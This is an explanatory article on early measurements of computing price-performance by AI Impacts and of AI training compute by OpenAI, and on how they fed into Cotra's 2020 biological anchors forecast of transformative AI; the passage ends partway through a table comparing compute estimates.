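# Early Measurements of AI Hardware Prices and Training Compute, and Their Use in the 2020 Biological Anchors Forecast

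## What a compute-based forecast has to measure

A compute-based forecast of AI estimates the year in which someone could afford the computation needed to train a transformative AI (TAI) system. The term "transformative" comes from Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaker. *What Open Philanthropy means by “transformative AI”* (Muehlhauser, 2019) defines it as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, completed a long forecast of this kind in mid-2020. The anchors in the title of her draft, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), are biological quantities that she compared with the computation required in order to estimate it, such as the computation a human brain performs between birth and adulthood.

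*Grokking Bioanchors*, a guide to the draft from Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, divides the forecast into two parts. The first is how much computation training would take with the methods of 2020. Cotra was very uncertain about this amount, and her median estimates under different hypotheses range from about 10^28 to about 10^41 arithmetic operations. The second is how affordable training will be, which depends on the price of computing, how much a developer will spend, and algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that reach the same result with less computation. Epoch AI calls this part relatively straightforward because forecasters can extend clear trends. The measurements that AI Impacts and OpenAI published between 2015 and 2020 concern the price and, less directly, the spending.

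Transformative AI need not arrive in the year when the computation to train it becomes affordable. Cotra considered only one route, in which developers train a single model and many running copies of it change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. According to Epoch AI, she thought her model overstated the chance of very early dates, because unforeseen obstacles such as regulation could delay developers after the computation became affordable. She thought it understated the chance of transformative AI by later dates, because researchers would probably have found routes by then other than scaling up the methods of 2020.

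Forecasters chose computation partly because they could count it. *AI and Compute* (OpenAI, 2018) named algorithms, data and computation as the drivers of AI progress and found only computation easy to quantify. Counting it still requires some care with units.

### From operations to delivered compute

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication of numbers with a fractional part. Multiplying 3.2 by 1.5 and then adding 0.7 takes two FLOP. FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second, measures speed. A machine that runs at 10^12 FLOP/s for 1,000 seconds performs 10^15 FLOP. The spelling "FLOPS" is ambiguous because writers use it for both the number of operations and the speed. AI Impacts uses it for speed. OpenAI's worked calculations use "TFLOPS" for the speed of a graphics chip and "GFLOPS" for the number of operations a network performs on one image.

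Training compute is the total FLOP used in a model's final training run. It excludes failed experiments and the computation the model does once in use. OpenAI argued for tracking this number rather than the speed of a single chip or the capacity of the largest data centre, because it was the most likely to correlate with how powerful the best models are. AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that begins OpenAI's modern series, took about 5 × 10^17 FLOP to train.

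Because such totals are unwieldy, OpenAI expressed them in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations per second sustained for a day (86,400 seconds), or 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP. Although its name includes "per second", the unit measures a total amount of computation, just as a kilowatt-hour measures an amount of energy. Training AlexNet took about 0.0058 petaflop/s-days.

Numeric precision is the number of bits a chip uses to store each number. Single precision uses 32 bits and half precision uses 16, and chips can usually perform more operations per second on the shorter numbers. If a chip reached 10^13 FLOP/s in single precision and 2 × 10^13 in half precision, its price-performance (FLOP/s divided by price) would be twice as high in half precision. Two price series are therefore comparable only if they use the same precision.

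Both of those speeds would be peak performance, the speed a chip would reach if every arithmetic unit worked in every cycle. Chipmakers print peak figures on datasheets. Real training runs are slower because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. The fraction of peak that a run achieves is its utilization. AlexNet's developers trained it for five to six days on two graphics processing units (GPUs, chips designed for rendering images that also suit neural networks), each with a peak of 1.58 × 10^12 FLOP/s. OpenAI assumed 33% utilization, which gives the figure of 0.0058 petaflop/s-days. It also counted the operations in the network directly and got 0.0054, which would put the actual utilization near 31%. The close agreement on this one model is encouraging, though OpenAI claimed accuracy only to within a factor of two or three. *Transformative AI and Compute*, a series of posts on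 the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that Cotra also adopted a utilization of about one third.

### Spending times price-performance

With these units, affordability comes down to one identity:

affordable training compute (FLOP) = spending (dollars) × price-performance (FLOP per dollar)

Price-performance also has a second common meaning, speed per dollar of purchase price (FLOP/s per dollar), and this is what hardware price lists yield most easily. To get from speed to quantity, a forecaster has to decide how long the chip will work and how hard:

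FLOP per dollar = peak FLOP/s × utilization × seconds of use ÷ cost

A hypothetical chip costs $5,000, has a peak of 3 × 10^13 FLOP/s, and runs at one third of that. Over two years of continuous use, or about 6.3 × 10^7 seconds, it delivers 6.3 × 10^20 FLOP, which is about 1.3 × 10^17 per dollar. Rounding down to 10^17 allows for the cost of electricity and buildings. At that rate, a developer with a million dollars can afford 10^23 FLOP, about 1,160 petaflop/s-days.

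The million dollars is the cost of using the chips, and buying them costs far more. To finish the run in two months, the developer needs about 1,900 chips, which cost about $9.5 million to buy, and the run uses up a twelfth of their working life. OpenAI made the same distinction in 2018, when it estimated that the hardware for the largest training runs cost single-digit millions of dollars to buy and added that the amortized cost was much lower. A forecaster who confuses the two costs can be off by a factor of ten.

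Researchers can also use the identity in reverse, to estimate what known models cost to train. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) records the type and number of chips, the training time and the utilization for each model, where developers published them, and combines these with rental and purchase prices.

For a forecast the growth rates matter more than the levels. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so if each rate is in orders of magnitude (factors of ten) per year, the rates simply add:

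growth of affordable compute = growth of spending + growth of price-performance

Suppose the developer's spending doubles every year (0.30 orders of magnitude per year) and FLOP per dollar doubles every three years (0.10 orders of magnitude per year). The compute the developer can afford then grows by 0.40 orders of magnitude per year. After ten years, spending has reached about $1 billion, each dollar buys ten times as much compute, and the developer can afford roughly 10^27 FLOP.

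Suppose that a transformative system would take 10^30 FLOP. If both trends continue, the developer reaches that in a little over 17 years, with a training run that costs about $178 billion. If spending instead stops growing at $1 billion in year ten, the remaining thousandfold increase has to come from cheaper hardware alone, which takes another 30 years. The same early growth can therefore lead to a forecast of 17 years or 40, depending on how much of it came from spending and how long spending can keep growing.

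No early dataset directly measured how much of the growth in training compute came from higher spending and how much from cheaper hardware. OpenAI estimated in 2018 that training compute doubled every 3.4 months, and AI Impacts' price series can be used to estimate how fast compute per dollar grew. A forecaster can subtract the growth rate of compute per dollar from that of training compute and treat the remainder as growth in spending. However, any error in either estimate carries over into the remainder, including error from differences between the chips in the price series and the chips that developers actually trained on.

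### Converting growth rates

The sources state growth in several forms, which must be converted before they can be compared. A quantity with a constant doubling time takes 3.32 times that long to grow tenfold, because 2 to the power 3.32 is about ten. Dividing one by the tenfold time in years gives orders of magnitude per year. For a yearly percentage, the tenfold time in years is 1 ÷ log₁₀(1 + rate). AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) summarizes work by the economist William Nordhaus, who found that computing performance for a given cost had improved by 55% a year since 1940. At that rate, a tenfold improvement takes 5.3 years, which AI Impacts rounds to five.

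| Trend | Doubling time | Time per factor of ten | Orders of magnitude per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moore's law | 2 years | 6.64 years | 0.151 |
| Speed per dollar of general-purpose processors (CPUs) | 2.32 years | 7.7 years | 0.130 |
| Nordhaus's cost series since 1940 | 1.6 years | 5.3 years | 0.19 |
| OpenAI's estimate for the largest training runs | 3.4 months | 11.3 months | 1.06 |

The first two rows come from Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance*, which credits the CPU figure to AI Impacts; the other two follow from the rates that Nordhaus and OpenAI gave. Only the figures in the last column can be added to combine trends. In the invented example, spending doubled every year and price-performance every three years, so their product doubled every nine months. Adding or averaging the doubling times would not give that result. A price that halves every three years is the same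 trend as price-performance that doubles every three years.

With inflation at 2% a year, a trend in constant dollars is about 0.009 orders of magnitude per year faster than the same trend in current dollars. This difference is negligible compared with OpenAI's rate, but it is about 7% of the CPU rate in the table. The series that AI Impacts collected in 2015 use different base years, with one in 2007 dollars and another in 2013 dollars. The base year affects the level of a series but not its slope.

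### Moore's law and the price of computing

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a dense chip doubles about every two years. Transistors are the switches that engineers use to build a chip's circuits. The law is not about speed or price, although people often cite it for both, and Epoch AI's table lists it as a trend in FLOP/s.

Speed has at times grown more slowly than transistor counts and at times faster. *Transformative AI and Compute* points out that designers can spend extra transistors on memory or additional cores, which may or may not make a given program faster, and that CPU speed kept up with Moore's Law only until about 2005. Moving neural networks from CPUs to GPUs, however, brought a large gain in speed that had little to do with transistor density. Prices can also change independently of transistor counts, because makers who redesign their chips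 less often can spread development costs over more sales and charge less for the same chip. AI Impacts estimated in 2015 that computing power per dollar had grown tenfold roughly every four years over the previous quarter of a century, which means it doubled about every 1.2 years, well ahead of the transistor count. AI Impacts' *2017 trend in the cost of computing* (2017) mentions that people sometimes call this trend the "price-performance Moore's Law", which is a fair name but makes it easy to confuse with the law about transistor counts.

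Even the doubling time in Moore's law varies from writer to writer. AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (2018) preserves the original wording of OpenAI's analysis, in which OpenAI took Moore's law to mean a doubling every 18 months and concluded that it would have yielded a twelvefold increase since 2012. OpenAI later changed the period to two years and the increase to sevenfold. The change did not affect the argument, because training compute had grown more than 300,000-fold.

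The choice matters more when estimating spending. If a forecaster subtracts Moore's law from the growth of training compute and attributes the rest to spending, the estimate wrongly includes gains from improvements in chip design and switches to better types of chip. *Transformative AI and Compute* warns against this. A forecast of what developers can afford needs prices for the chips they train on.

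### Who made the measurements, and when

Katja Grace and Paul Christiano started AI Impacts in 2014 as a small research project on questions about the future of AI that bear on practical decisions. It was housed at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, California. Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez wrote OpenAI's analysis when OpenAI was a not-for-profit research company, according to iTnews' *AI's compute hunger outpaces Moore's law*. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, made grants to reduce risks from advanced AI and employed researchers such as Cotra to inform those grants. The three organizations had close ties. Open Philanthropy had given AI Impacts over $180,000 by July 2022, according to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *AI Impacts*. Cotra's project grew out of discussions with Amodei and Christiano, who were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy,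 though she stressed that the conclusions were her own. Her hardware inputs therefore came from a small circle of people who knew one another's work, and people outside that circle did not check the inputs substantially until after 2020.

AI Impacts posted its survey of long-run computing costs on 10 March 2015 and its page on recent prices on 11 November 2017. OpenAI published its analysis on 16 May 2018. In March 2020 AI Impacts published a study of GPU prices. Cotra dated her draft July 2020 and released it on the forum LessWrong on 18 September, in a post titled *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020). Several of these texts changed after publication. AI Impacts' 2015 page now includes price data up to 2017, and OpenAI revised its doubling time from 3.5 months to 3.4.

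## AI Impacts' price series of 2015 and 2017: a long trend and a slower recent one

In March 2015, AI Impacts used four existing compilations of computer prices and speeds to estimate how long computing power per dollar took to grow tenfold, and compared the results. Growth had been tenfold roughly every four years for the previous quarter of a century. In November 2017, AI Impacts assembled two new datasets to see whether the trend still held, and found tenfold growth every 10 to 16 years. Both estimates were available on its website in 2018. Over two decades, the older rate multiplies computing power per dollar by 100,000, and the newer one by between 18 and 100.

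Price-performance in this section means speed per dollar of purchase price, except in the work of Nordhaus, who measured cost in another way.

### Four compilations of long-run prices

The compilations use three measures of speed. MIPS (millions of instructions per second) counts basic processor instructions, such as adding two numbers or moving a number to another place in memory. MSOPS (millions of standard operations per second) counts standard operations, each defined as a weighted mixture of additions and multiplications. FLOPS again measures floating-point speed. A computer that does well on one measure usually does well on the others, but the three can grow at different rates.

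Nordhaus (2001), in *The Progress of Computing*, covered the longest period, from clerks who added by hand in the nineteenth century to the personal computers of 2001. He found usable prices and speeds for 107 devices. Because no single test suits both an adding machine and a Pentium, he spliced several measures into one scale. For older machines he relied on a formula by Hans Moravec, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University:

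computer power ∝ (6 + log₂(memory) + word length) ÷ ((7 × addition time + multiplication time) ÷ 8)

The top line approximates how many bits of information one operation produces. The bottom line is the average time per operation for a machine that does seven additions for every multiplication. A machine that adds in one microsecond and multiplies in five, for example, averages 1.5 microseconds. For recent machines, Nordhaus switched to benchmark programs, which time a computer on a fixed set of tasks, and he calibrated the scale so that one unit is about one MIPS.

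Nordhaus also calculated cost differently. He assumed that each machine cost its owner 10% of its price a year in interest and 30% in depreciation, plus running costs, and worked 2,000 hours a year. His series therefore gives the cost of performing a million operations, whereas the other compilations divide a machine's price by its speed. AI Impacts noticed that Nordhaus's vertical axis was about seven orders of magnitude away from other sources and suspected a labelling error, but the difference in method probably explains the gap. There are 7.2 million seconds in 2,000 hours, so if owning a machine costs 40% of its price per year, a million operations cost about 18 million times less than hardware that performs a million operations per second. This shifts the level of the series but barely changes its slope.

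Nordhaus's average of 55% a year since 1940 covers decades with very different growth rates. AI Impacts read his figures as growth of under 30% a year in the 1960s and 1970s and around 80% after 1980. A tenfold gain takes 3.9 years at 80% a year and 8.8 years at 30%.

The next compilation comes from Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation Roadmap* (2008), a study of what it would take to simulate a human brain on a computer. They fitted exponential trends to prices and speeds in a list kept by John McCallum. A surviving copy, McCallum's *CPU Price Performance 1944-2003*, has separate columns for MIPS and for LINPACK, a benchmark that measures a computer's speed in FLOPS as it solves a large system of linear equations. In constant 2007 dollars, MIPS per dollar grew tenfold every 5.6 years and LINPACK FLOPS per dollar every 7.7 years. Bootstrapping, which refits the trend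 to many random resamples of the data, gave 95% ranges of 5.3 to 5.9 years for MIPS and 6.5 to 9.2 years for FLOPS. Sandberg and Bostrom too found that growth in MIPS per dollar had slowed in the 1970s and 1980s and then sped up, most recently to a factor of ten every 3.5 years.

In *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology* (2014), Luke Muehlhauser and Lila Rieber checked the popular claim that every aspect of information technology improves exponentially. They found that the cost of some kinds of computer memory had stopped falling at its old pace, but that computations per dollar had kept rising at the old pace. To measure computations per dollar, they added prices from hardware review sites to a dataset that Heebyung Koh and Christopher Magee had published in 2006. AI Impacts read their chart as a gain of 14.2 orders of magnitude in MIPS per dollar over 74 years,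 or one every 5.2 years. Between 2000 and 2014 the gain was 3.5 orders of magnitude, or one every four years.

Wikipedia's table of the cost of a gigaFLOPS (10^9 FLOPS) was the shortest and weakest of the four. It listed hardware that could in theory reach that speed, along with the hardware's price in 2013 dollars. The cost fell by 14 orders of magnitude in the 54 years to 2015, or one every 3.9 years. From 1997 to 2015, it fell by 5.7, or one every 3.2 years.

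| Compilation | Measure per dollar | Period | Years per factor of ten, whole period | Years per factor of ten, latest stretch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus | MSOPS | 1940–2001 | about 5 | about 4 (from 1980) |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | MIPS | 1940s to early 2000s | 5.6 | 3.5 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | FLOPS (LINPACK) | to early 2000s | 7.7 | no estimate |
| Muehlhauser and Rieber | MIPS | 1940–2014 | about 5 | 4 (from 2000) |
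| Wikipedia's table | FLOPS (theoretical) | 1961–2015 | 3.9 | about 3 (from 1997) |

AI Impacts based its quarter-century figure of four years on the last column, which it read as ranging from 3.5 to 4 years. Its figure for the Wikipedia data after 1997 is slightly outside that range. The periods also differ, and only Muehlhauser and Rieber's data and the Wikipedia table continue past 2002.

### Why 7.7 years rather than four

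The two long-run estimates in FLOPS differ widely. Sandberg and Bostrom's rate, a factor of ten every 7.7 years, amounts to seven orders of magnitude over 54 years, while Wikipedia's table shows fourteen. AI Impacts chose the slower rate because Wikipedia had only two entries from before 1990, while Sandberg and Bostrom had on the order of hundreds.

Wikipedia's table has two early entries, so the slope depends almost entirely on which machines someone picked for them. The selection rule also changed partway through. For years when no single computer could reach a gigaFLOPS, the table gave the cost of buying enough copies of "a fast computing platform" to reach that speed together. Later entries used the least expensive machine that could reach it alone. Fast early computers were not necessarily cheap per operation, so a table that starts with fast machines and ends with cheap ones can exaggerate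 the fall in price.

AI Impacts also distrusted the table's most recent entry, the 2015 price. Its researchers spent about half an hour trying to confirm it, but every price they found was more than ten times higher. This problem is much less serious than the weakness at the early end of the table. If the 2015 price were ten times too low, the whole-period rate would change only from 3.9 years to 4.2, and the rate since 1997 from 3.2 to 3.8.

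Between these two sources, the preference for 7.7 years is sound, but the figure covers only CPUs on one benchmark, up to the early 2000s. Floating-point speed also grew more slowly than MIPS in McCallum's data. Sandberg and Bostrom found that it rose as MIPS to the power 0.89, which alone would lengthen the tenfold time from 5.6 years to about 6.3. That explains only about a third of the gap between their two rates. Noise could explain some of the rest, since the range around 7.7 is wide.

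### How many independent measurements there were

Three studies put the tenfold time for MIPS and MSOPS over the whole period between 5 and 5.6 years, but two of them draw heavily on the same data, so their agreement mainly shows that two teams handled that data consistently. Much of Nordhaus's data came from Moravec, as did most of the Koh and Magee data that Muehlhauser and Rieber extended. If Moravec had the price of a 1940s machine wrong, the mistake would tilt both studies' slopes in the same direction.

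AI Impacts knew this and counted the two Moravec-based studies together, described the others only as apparently more independent, and listed a check of Moravec's data as remaining work. Nordhaus had already done much of that check in a revised version of *The Progress of Computing* (Nordhaus 2002). He reported that Moravec's figures had little documentation and that some were inaccurate, so he went back to original sources such as the US Army's technical surveys of early computers. Estimates of the speed of the same early machine still differed by as much as a factor of three. The revision covered 187 devices and lowered the estimate of average growth since 1940 from 55% a year to close to 50%, which lengthens the time for a tenfold increase from 5.3 years to 5.7.

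For recent machines, the revised Nordhaus series drew on McCallum's list, which Sandberg and Bostrom also used, so the two series again share data, this time at the recent end.

Shared errors have a limited effect on a rate measured over 70 years. A tenfold mistake in Muehlhauser and Rieber's earliest machines would change 14.2 orders of magnitude to 13.2 and the tenfold time from 5.2 years to 5.6. The choice of period matters more. Moravec (1998), in *ROBOT*, plotted the computing power that $1,000 bought in 150 machines from 1900 to 1997. He described the growth as faster than exponential, since a thousandfold gain had once taken 20 years and by then took ten. The tenfold time had therefore fallen from 6.7 years to 3.3. Doyne Farmer, Gonzales and colleagues tested six of Koh and Magee's series, including speed of computation, and statistically rejected a simple exponential in every one.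 The long-run rate is thus an average over faster and slower periods, and it changes with the starting year. AI Impacts would have found a lower average rate if it had started before 1940, since Muehlhauser and Rieber's chart shows a gain of only 2.4 orders of magnitude in the 48 years before then.

### The two datasets of 2017

By 2017 AI Impacts was asking more narrowly whether prices in the previous few years were still on the long trend, which requires much better data to answer. A price that is wrong by a factor of ten barely affects a trend spanning 14 orders of magnitude. But at one order of magnitude every four years, the gain over five years is only about 18-fold, and the same error would obscure most of it.

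AI Impacts looked for launch prices, release dates and performance on LINPACK or a similar benchmark, and had trouble with all three. Some sources gave a figure in FLOPS without explaining how it was obtained. In two cases, the same benchmark gave substantially different results for the same machine at different times, apparently because the benchmark's makers had updated it. Many products had no recorded launch price. AI Impacts could still establish that GPUs were substantially cheaper for their speed than CPUs, supercomputers or rented computing, so it built both series from GPUs.

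For its first series, AI Impacts collected peak single-precision speeds from Wikipedia's lists of Nvidia and AMD GPUs and of Intel's Xeon Phi processors. It believed most of the prices were the makers' recommended prices at launch, though it had checked only a few, and it left out machines without a listed price. It reported no fitted trend for this series and instead read the rate off the chart. The best price-performance had improved by somewhere between half an order of magnitude in eight years and a full order of magnitude in ten years. This gives a range of 10 to 16 years per factor of ten, or a doubling every 3.0 to 4.8 years. The range is wide because a line along the top edge of a cloud of points can be drawn in many ways.

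Excluding chips without a listed price could matter for AI. The data would miss any processors sold mainly to businesses at negotiated prices, and their price-performance might have changed differently. Using peak speeds is a smaller concern, because AI Impacts expected them to exceed actual speeds by a roughly constant factor, which would not change the slope of the trend.

The other series came from Passmark, a company that collects benchmark results from users' computers and publishes a ranking of GPUs by performance per dollar. AI Impacts used the Internet Archive to recover old versions of the ranking, with the prices at the time. These are active prices, so the 2013 ranking could include a 2010 card that had become cheap. AI Impacts knew little about how Passmark measured performance or where its prices came from, so the level of the series is hard to compare with anything else. The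 trend should be less affected.

The highest values in the ranking were unreliable, appearing in one version and disappearing in the next. A real advance should persist, since hardware that is cheap in 2012 should still be cheap in 2013. In similar data for CPUs, the top values had dropped sharply at one point, which AI Impacts attributed to a change in the benchmark. It therefore tracked the 95th percentile of the top 50 cards, roughly the third-best card, as a proxy for the cheapest real hardware. This value fitted an exponential well, doubling every 3.7 years and growing tenfold every 12.

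The Passmark result falls inside the range from the Wikipedia data, even though the two series use different prices and different measures of speed. This agreement is stronger corroboration than the 2015 compilations could provide. But both series cover only one type of product, mostly from the same two manufacturers, and the same team processed both.

AI Impacts also warned that its way of finding errors could bias its results. When a calculation gave a result its researchers could not believe, they looked for a mistake. This check misses errors that produce plausible results, so AI Impacts expected the remaining errors to favour results it found believable. It knew of no good remedy except to invite others to check. The direction of the bias depends on what the researchers expected, which they did not record. If they expected the four-year trend to continue, the bias worked against the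 slow rate they published, which would make that rate more credible. If they already suspected a slowdown, the bias favoured the slow rate.

### Double precision and rented computing

By contrast, the same GPUs' double-precision (64-bit) speed per dollar did not improve over five years and ended markedly lower. AI Impacts did not treat this as a halt in hardware progress. Many of the cards reportedly could not do double-precision arithmetic at all or did it up to 32 times more slowly, and few buyers of graphics cards needed it. Manufacturers were probably giving up double-precision speed to gain single-precision speed.

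That reasoning is plausible, but it also applies to single precision. If manufacturers later favoured 16-bit (half-precision) arithmetic because neural networks tolerate it, a single-precision series would understate progress for AI in the same way. AI Impacts' *2019 recent trends in GPU price per FLOPS* therefore tracked half precision and the special operations of Nvidia's Tensor Cores (circuits for deep learning) alongside single precision.

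AI Impacts left rented computing out of the analysis because of its price. In 2015 renting had cost around a hundred times as much as other ways of getting the same speed, so AI Impacts considered it uncompetitive and thought hardware might account for only a small part of what renters paid. The price of one large Amazon server, reserved for three years and paid in advance, fell from $1.17 an hour in April 2015 to $0.621 in October 2017. At that rate the price halves about every 2.7 years, somewhat faster than in either GPU series. Two prices for one product cannot establish a trend, but they are not evidence that progress had slowed for renters.

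AI Impacts treated Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), chips designed for machine learning, in the same way, and estimated their price-performance at 1.05 gigaFLOPS per dollar, far behind GPUs. This estimate appears to be based on a rental price that AI Impacts added after the original publication. In February 2018 Google began renting out TPUs with a peak of 180 teraFLOPS for $6.50 an hour. Three years of continuous rental at that price costs about $171,000, which works out at 1.05 gigaFLOPS per dollar. A rental price includes electricity, cooling, buildings, staff and the owner's profit, which the GPU prices leave out.

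A reader of AI Impacts (2017) asked why Google's offer looked so much cheaper than the GPU figures. He first blamed a difference in number formats, but withdrew the point because he had confused two generations of the chip. AI Impacts replied that it was still puzzled, because specialists seemed to regard TPUs as much better than other hardware and the price data did not support this. It guessed that Google charged its customers far more than the chips cost to run. Neither series shows what a company would pay to use chips it builds itself.

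AI Impacts also excluded two other kinds of machine. The top supercomputers cost around $3 per gigaFLOPS. The best of the popular CPUs tested with the benchmark Geekbench cost about $0.71 per gigaFLOPS. But results from different versions of Geekbench differed by a factor of five, which is more than GPUs had improved from 2011 to 2017.

### Whether progress had slowed

AI Impacts claimed that prices were falling more slowly than on the 25-year trend, but also that there was no sign of the decline slowing between 2011 and 2017. Both claims can be true if GPU prices fell slowly and steadily throughout that period. Any slowdown then either happened earlier or is a product of comparing unlike things.

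The size of the gap helps to separate these possibilities. Over the six years from 2011 to 2017, a factor of ten every four years would have made GPUs about 32 times better per dollar. A factor of ten every 7.7 years would have made them 6 times better, and the Passmark trend made them 3.2 times better. Mistakes in launch prices probably could not hide a tenfold difference, so GPU performance per dollar almost certainly grew more slowly than the four-year trend in those years. The Passmark trend differs from the 7.7-year trend by less than a factor of two, which is weak evidence of any change given the state of the data.

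The trends also cover different machines. Wikipedia's table moved from other computers to GPUs in its later years, so the fast rate since 1997 includes a one-time gain from switching to a cheaper type of processor. A GPU-only series starts after that switch and would show slower growth even if each type of chip had kept improving at the same pace.

This explanation does not work for the other recent estimates. Muehlhauser and Rieber's data appeared to contain only CPUs, and MIPS per dollar still grew tenfold every four years between 2000 and 2014. Their series is the best candidate for a like-for-like test because it overlaps with the GPU data for three years. AI Impacts thought the series fell off sharply at the end, which would suggest a real slowdown in CPUs, but Muehlhauser and Rieber saw continuing exponential growth in the same data. They did warn that this growth might not last because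 of "dark silicon", the transistors that have to stay switched off because a chip would overheat if it powered them all at once. The series was compiled from several review sites, and a few points at its end are not enough to show whether CPU progress slowed.

Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2013) presented evidence that semiconductor technology had continued to advance rapidly after 2004, in reply to suggestions that information technology's contribution to productivity had ended. Their evidence concerns chip technology, which need not improve at the same rate as the computing users get for their money. In his revised paper, Nordhaus found that computer power grew 12% a year faster than transistor density from 1982 to 2001. In a preliminary comparison of benchmarks for 1992 to 2002, he also found that performance improved significantly more slowly on ordinary office software than on the scientific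 tests he had used, so even the fast growth of the 1990s depended partly on the task.

Growth had also been slow before. On AI Impacts' reading of Nordhaus, it was less than 30% a year in the 1960s and 1970s. It recovered after 1980. Six years at the Passmark rate of about 21% a year would not look extraordinary next to those two decades. A forecaster could not tell from the 2017 data whether the slow rate was a new long-run trend or another temporary slowdown.

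Earlier GPU data would have helped. In 2018 the Median Group, a research organization, compiled prices and speeds for 223 Nvidia and AMD cards, a dataset that Epoch AI later combined with a larger one. An online forum post that year presented a trend in GPU price-performance, and commenters discussed a period of unusually fast improvement between 2007 and 2012. One of them connected it with CUDA, Nvidia's software for running general programs on graphics cards, first released in 2007. On this account, manufacturers were redesigning gaming chips for general computing, and the rapid gains ended when the redesign was complete. If so, AI Impacts' data, which covered the years from around 2011 onwards, mostly captured the slower phase that followed.

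The analysts in that discussion had fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the data, weighting each point by the square root of its value. Since later cards generally had higher values, recent years counted for more. They explained that the points did not lie on a straight line even on a logarithmic scale. A reader who saw the unweighted version thought it a better fit for a single exponential, and suggested that anyone who disagreed should fit two exponentials joined at some date. The analysts liked this idea. A forecast from a single line through all the years mixes the fast and slow phases, while a forecast from two joined lines extends only the slow one.

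### Objections to dollars per FLOPS

The longest criticism in the same discussion was that purchase price per unit of speed was the wrong thing to measure, whatever the trend. It was based on several complaints, some stronger than others.

One criticism was that electricity and data centres, which the series left out, cost more than the chips. How far this is true depends on the card. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, a 250-watt card running continuously for two years uses about $440 of electricity. That nearly doubles the cost of a $500 gaming card but adds only about 9% to that of a $5,000 professional card. AI Impacts was looking for the cheapest hardware per FLOPS, so it favoured cards like the $500 one, for which leaving out these costs makes the most difference. The critic also quoted annual data-centre costs of $5,467 per kilowatt for large sites and up to $26,495 for small ones. Even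 the lower figure comes to about $2,700 for the same card over two years. But if part of that pays for the computers themselves, adding it to the price of the card would count the hardware twice.

Running costs change the trend only if they fall at a different rate from purchase prices. The critic argued that energy efficiency was improving much faster than prices were falling. He compared a 2014 Nvidia accelerator, at 30 gigaFLOPS per watt, with Google's first TPU, at 575 to 2,300, and a planned chip, at 24,000. The two later chips performed simpler operations at low precision, and the TPU could run trained networks but not train them. Much of the apparent gain therefore comes from a change in what counts as an operation. Another participant thought the figures were too unreliable to be worth arguing about.

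The objection about specialized chips is stronger. Researchers had moved from CPUs to GPUs around 2012, and from 2016 manufacturers offered chips with circuits made for neural networks. The critic estimated the gain from each move at one or two orders of magnitude. That may be too high, but even a single tenfold gain equals 12 years of progress at the Passmark rate, and a price series for ordinary GPUs would not show it. His opponent answered that GPUs still had the best price-performance and that their speed on simple operations should rise in step with their FLOPS. This was reasonable for the GPUs of 2008 to 2016, the years he had examined, but it would fail once manufacturers added circuits that sped up only the operations neural networks use.

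The remaining complaints concerned how much people would pay and how much hardware they could use at once. A research team that costs $5 million a year costs almost $14,000 a day, so an employer may pay more per FLOP for a machine that finishes sooner. Early GPUs exchanged data too slowly for many of them to work on one network, but by 2018 developers could connect thousands. Both factors make it worthwhile to buy many more FLOPs for a single training run without making each one cheaper, which is a reason to expect training compute to grow faster than hardware prices fall.

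## OpenAI's 2018 estimate that training compute doubled every 3.4 months

For OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez estimated the compute used to train each of fifteen AI models that had appeared since 2012, then fitted a straight line to the estimates on a logarithmic scale. On that line, training compute doubles every 3.4 months. Over most of the same period, GPU price-performance doubled only every three to five years in AI Impacts' two series.

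The chart begins with AlexNet and its contemporaries and ends in 2017 with AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, two DeepMind programs that learned board games by playing against themselves. Amodei and Hernandez chose relatively well-known models that had used a lot of compute for their time and whose developers had published enough detail to estimate that compute.

OpenAI counted each addition and each multiplication as one operation, regardless of numeric precision. A developer who switched from 32-bit to 16-bit arithmetic and got twice as many operations out of the same chips would therefore double the training compute. A forecaster who estimated spending growth by subtracting AI Impacts' single-precision price trend from the compute trend would mistake that gain for extra spending.

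### Two ways to count

When a model's developers had described it fully, OpenAI counted the arithmetic directly. AlexNet needs about 0.75 billion multiply-and-add pairs to process one image, and each pair is two operations. Training also involves a backward pass, which works out how to adjust the network after each error and takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, so the total is three times the forward pass alone. AlexNet's developers ran through 1.2 million images 90 times:

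0.75 × 10^9 × 2 × 3 × 1.2 × 10^6 × 90 ≈ 4.9 × 10^17 FLOP

OpenAI reported 4.7 × 10^17, or 0.0054 petaflop/s-days, presumably from less rounded inputs.

For models with less documentation, OpenAI started from the hardware. For AlexNet, with two GPUs, 5.5 days (475,200 seconds) and 33% utilization, the calculation is:

2 × 1.58 × 10^12 FLOP/s × 475,200 s × 0.33 ≈ 5.0 × 10^17 FLOP

OpenAI drew on its own experience to assume 33% utilization for GPUs and 17% for CPUs. It used other values where it knew more, such as 50% for the speech recognizer Deep Speech 2, whose paper Amodei had co-written.

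OpenAI made most of its estimates by counting operations and a significant minority from GPU time. It compared the two methods where it could use both, and published both calculations for five models. In most cases, it also confirmed the result with the model's developers.

| Model | Task | Operations counted (petaflop/s-days) | GPU time (petaflop/s-days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | image recognition | 0.0054 | 0.0058 |
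| Seq2Seq | translation | 0.085 | 0.093 |
| VGG | image recognition | 0.098 | 0.12 |
| Deep Speech 2 | speech recognition | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Neural Architecture Search | automated network design | 22 | 31 |

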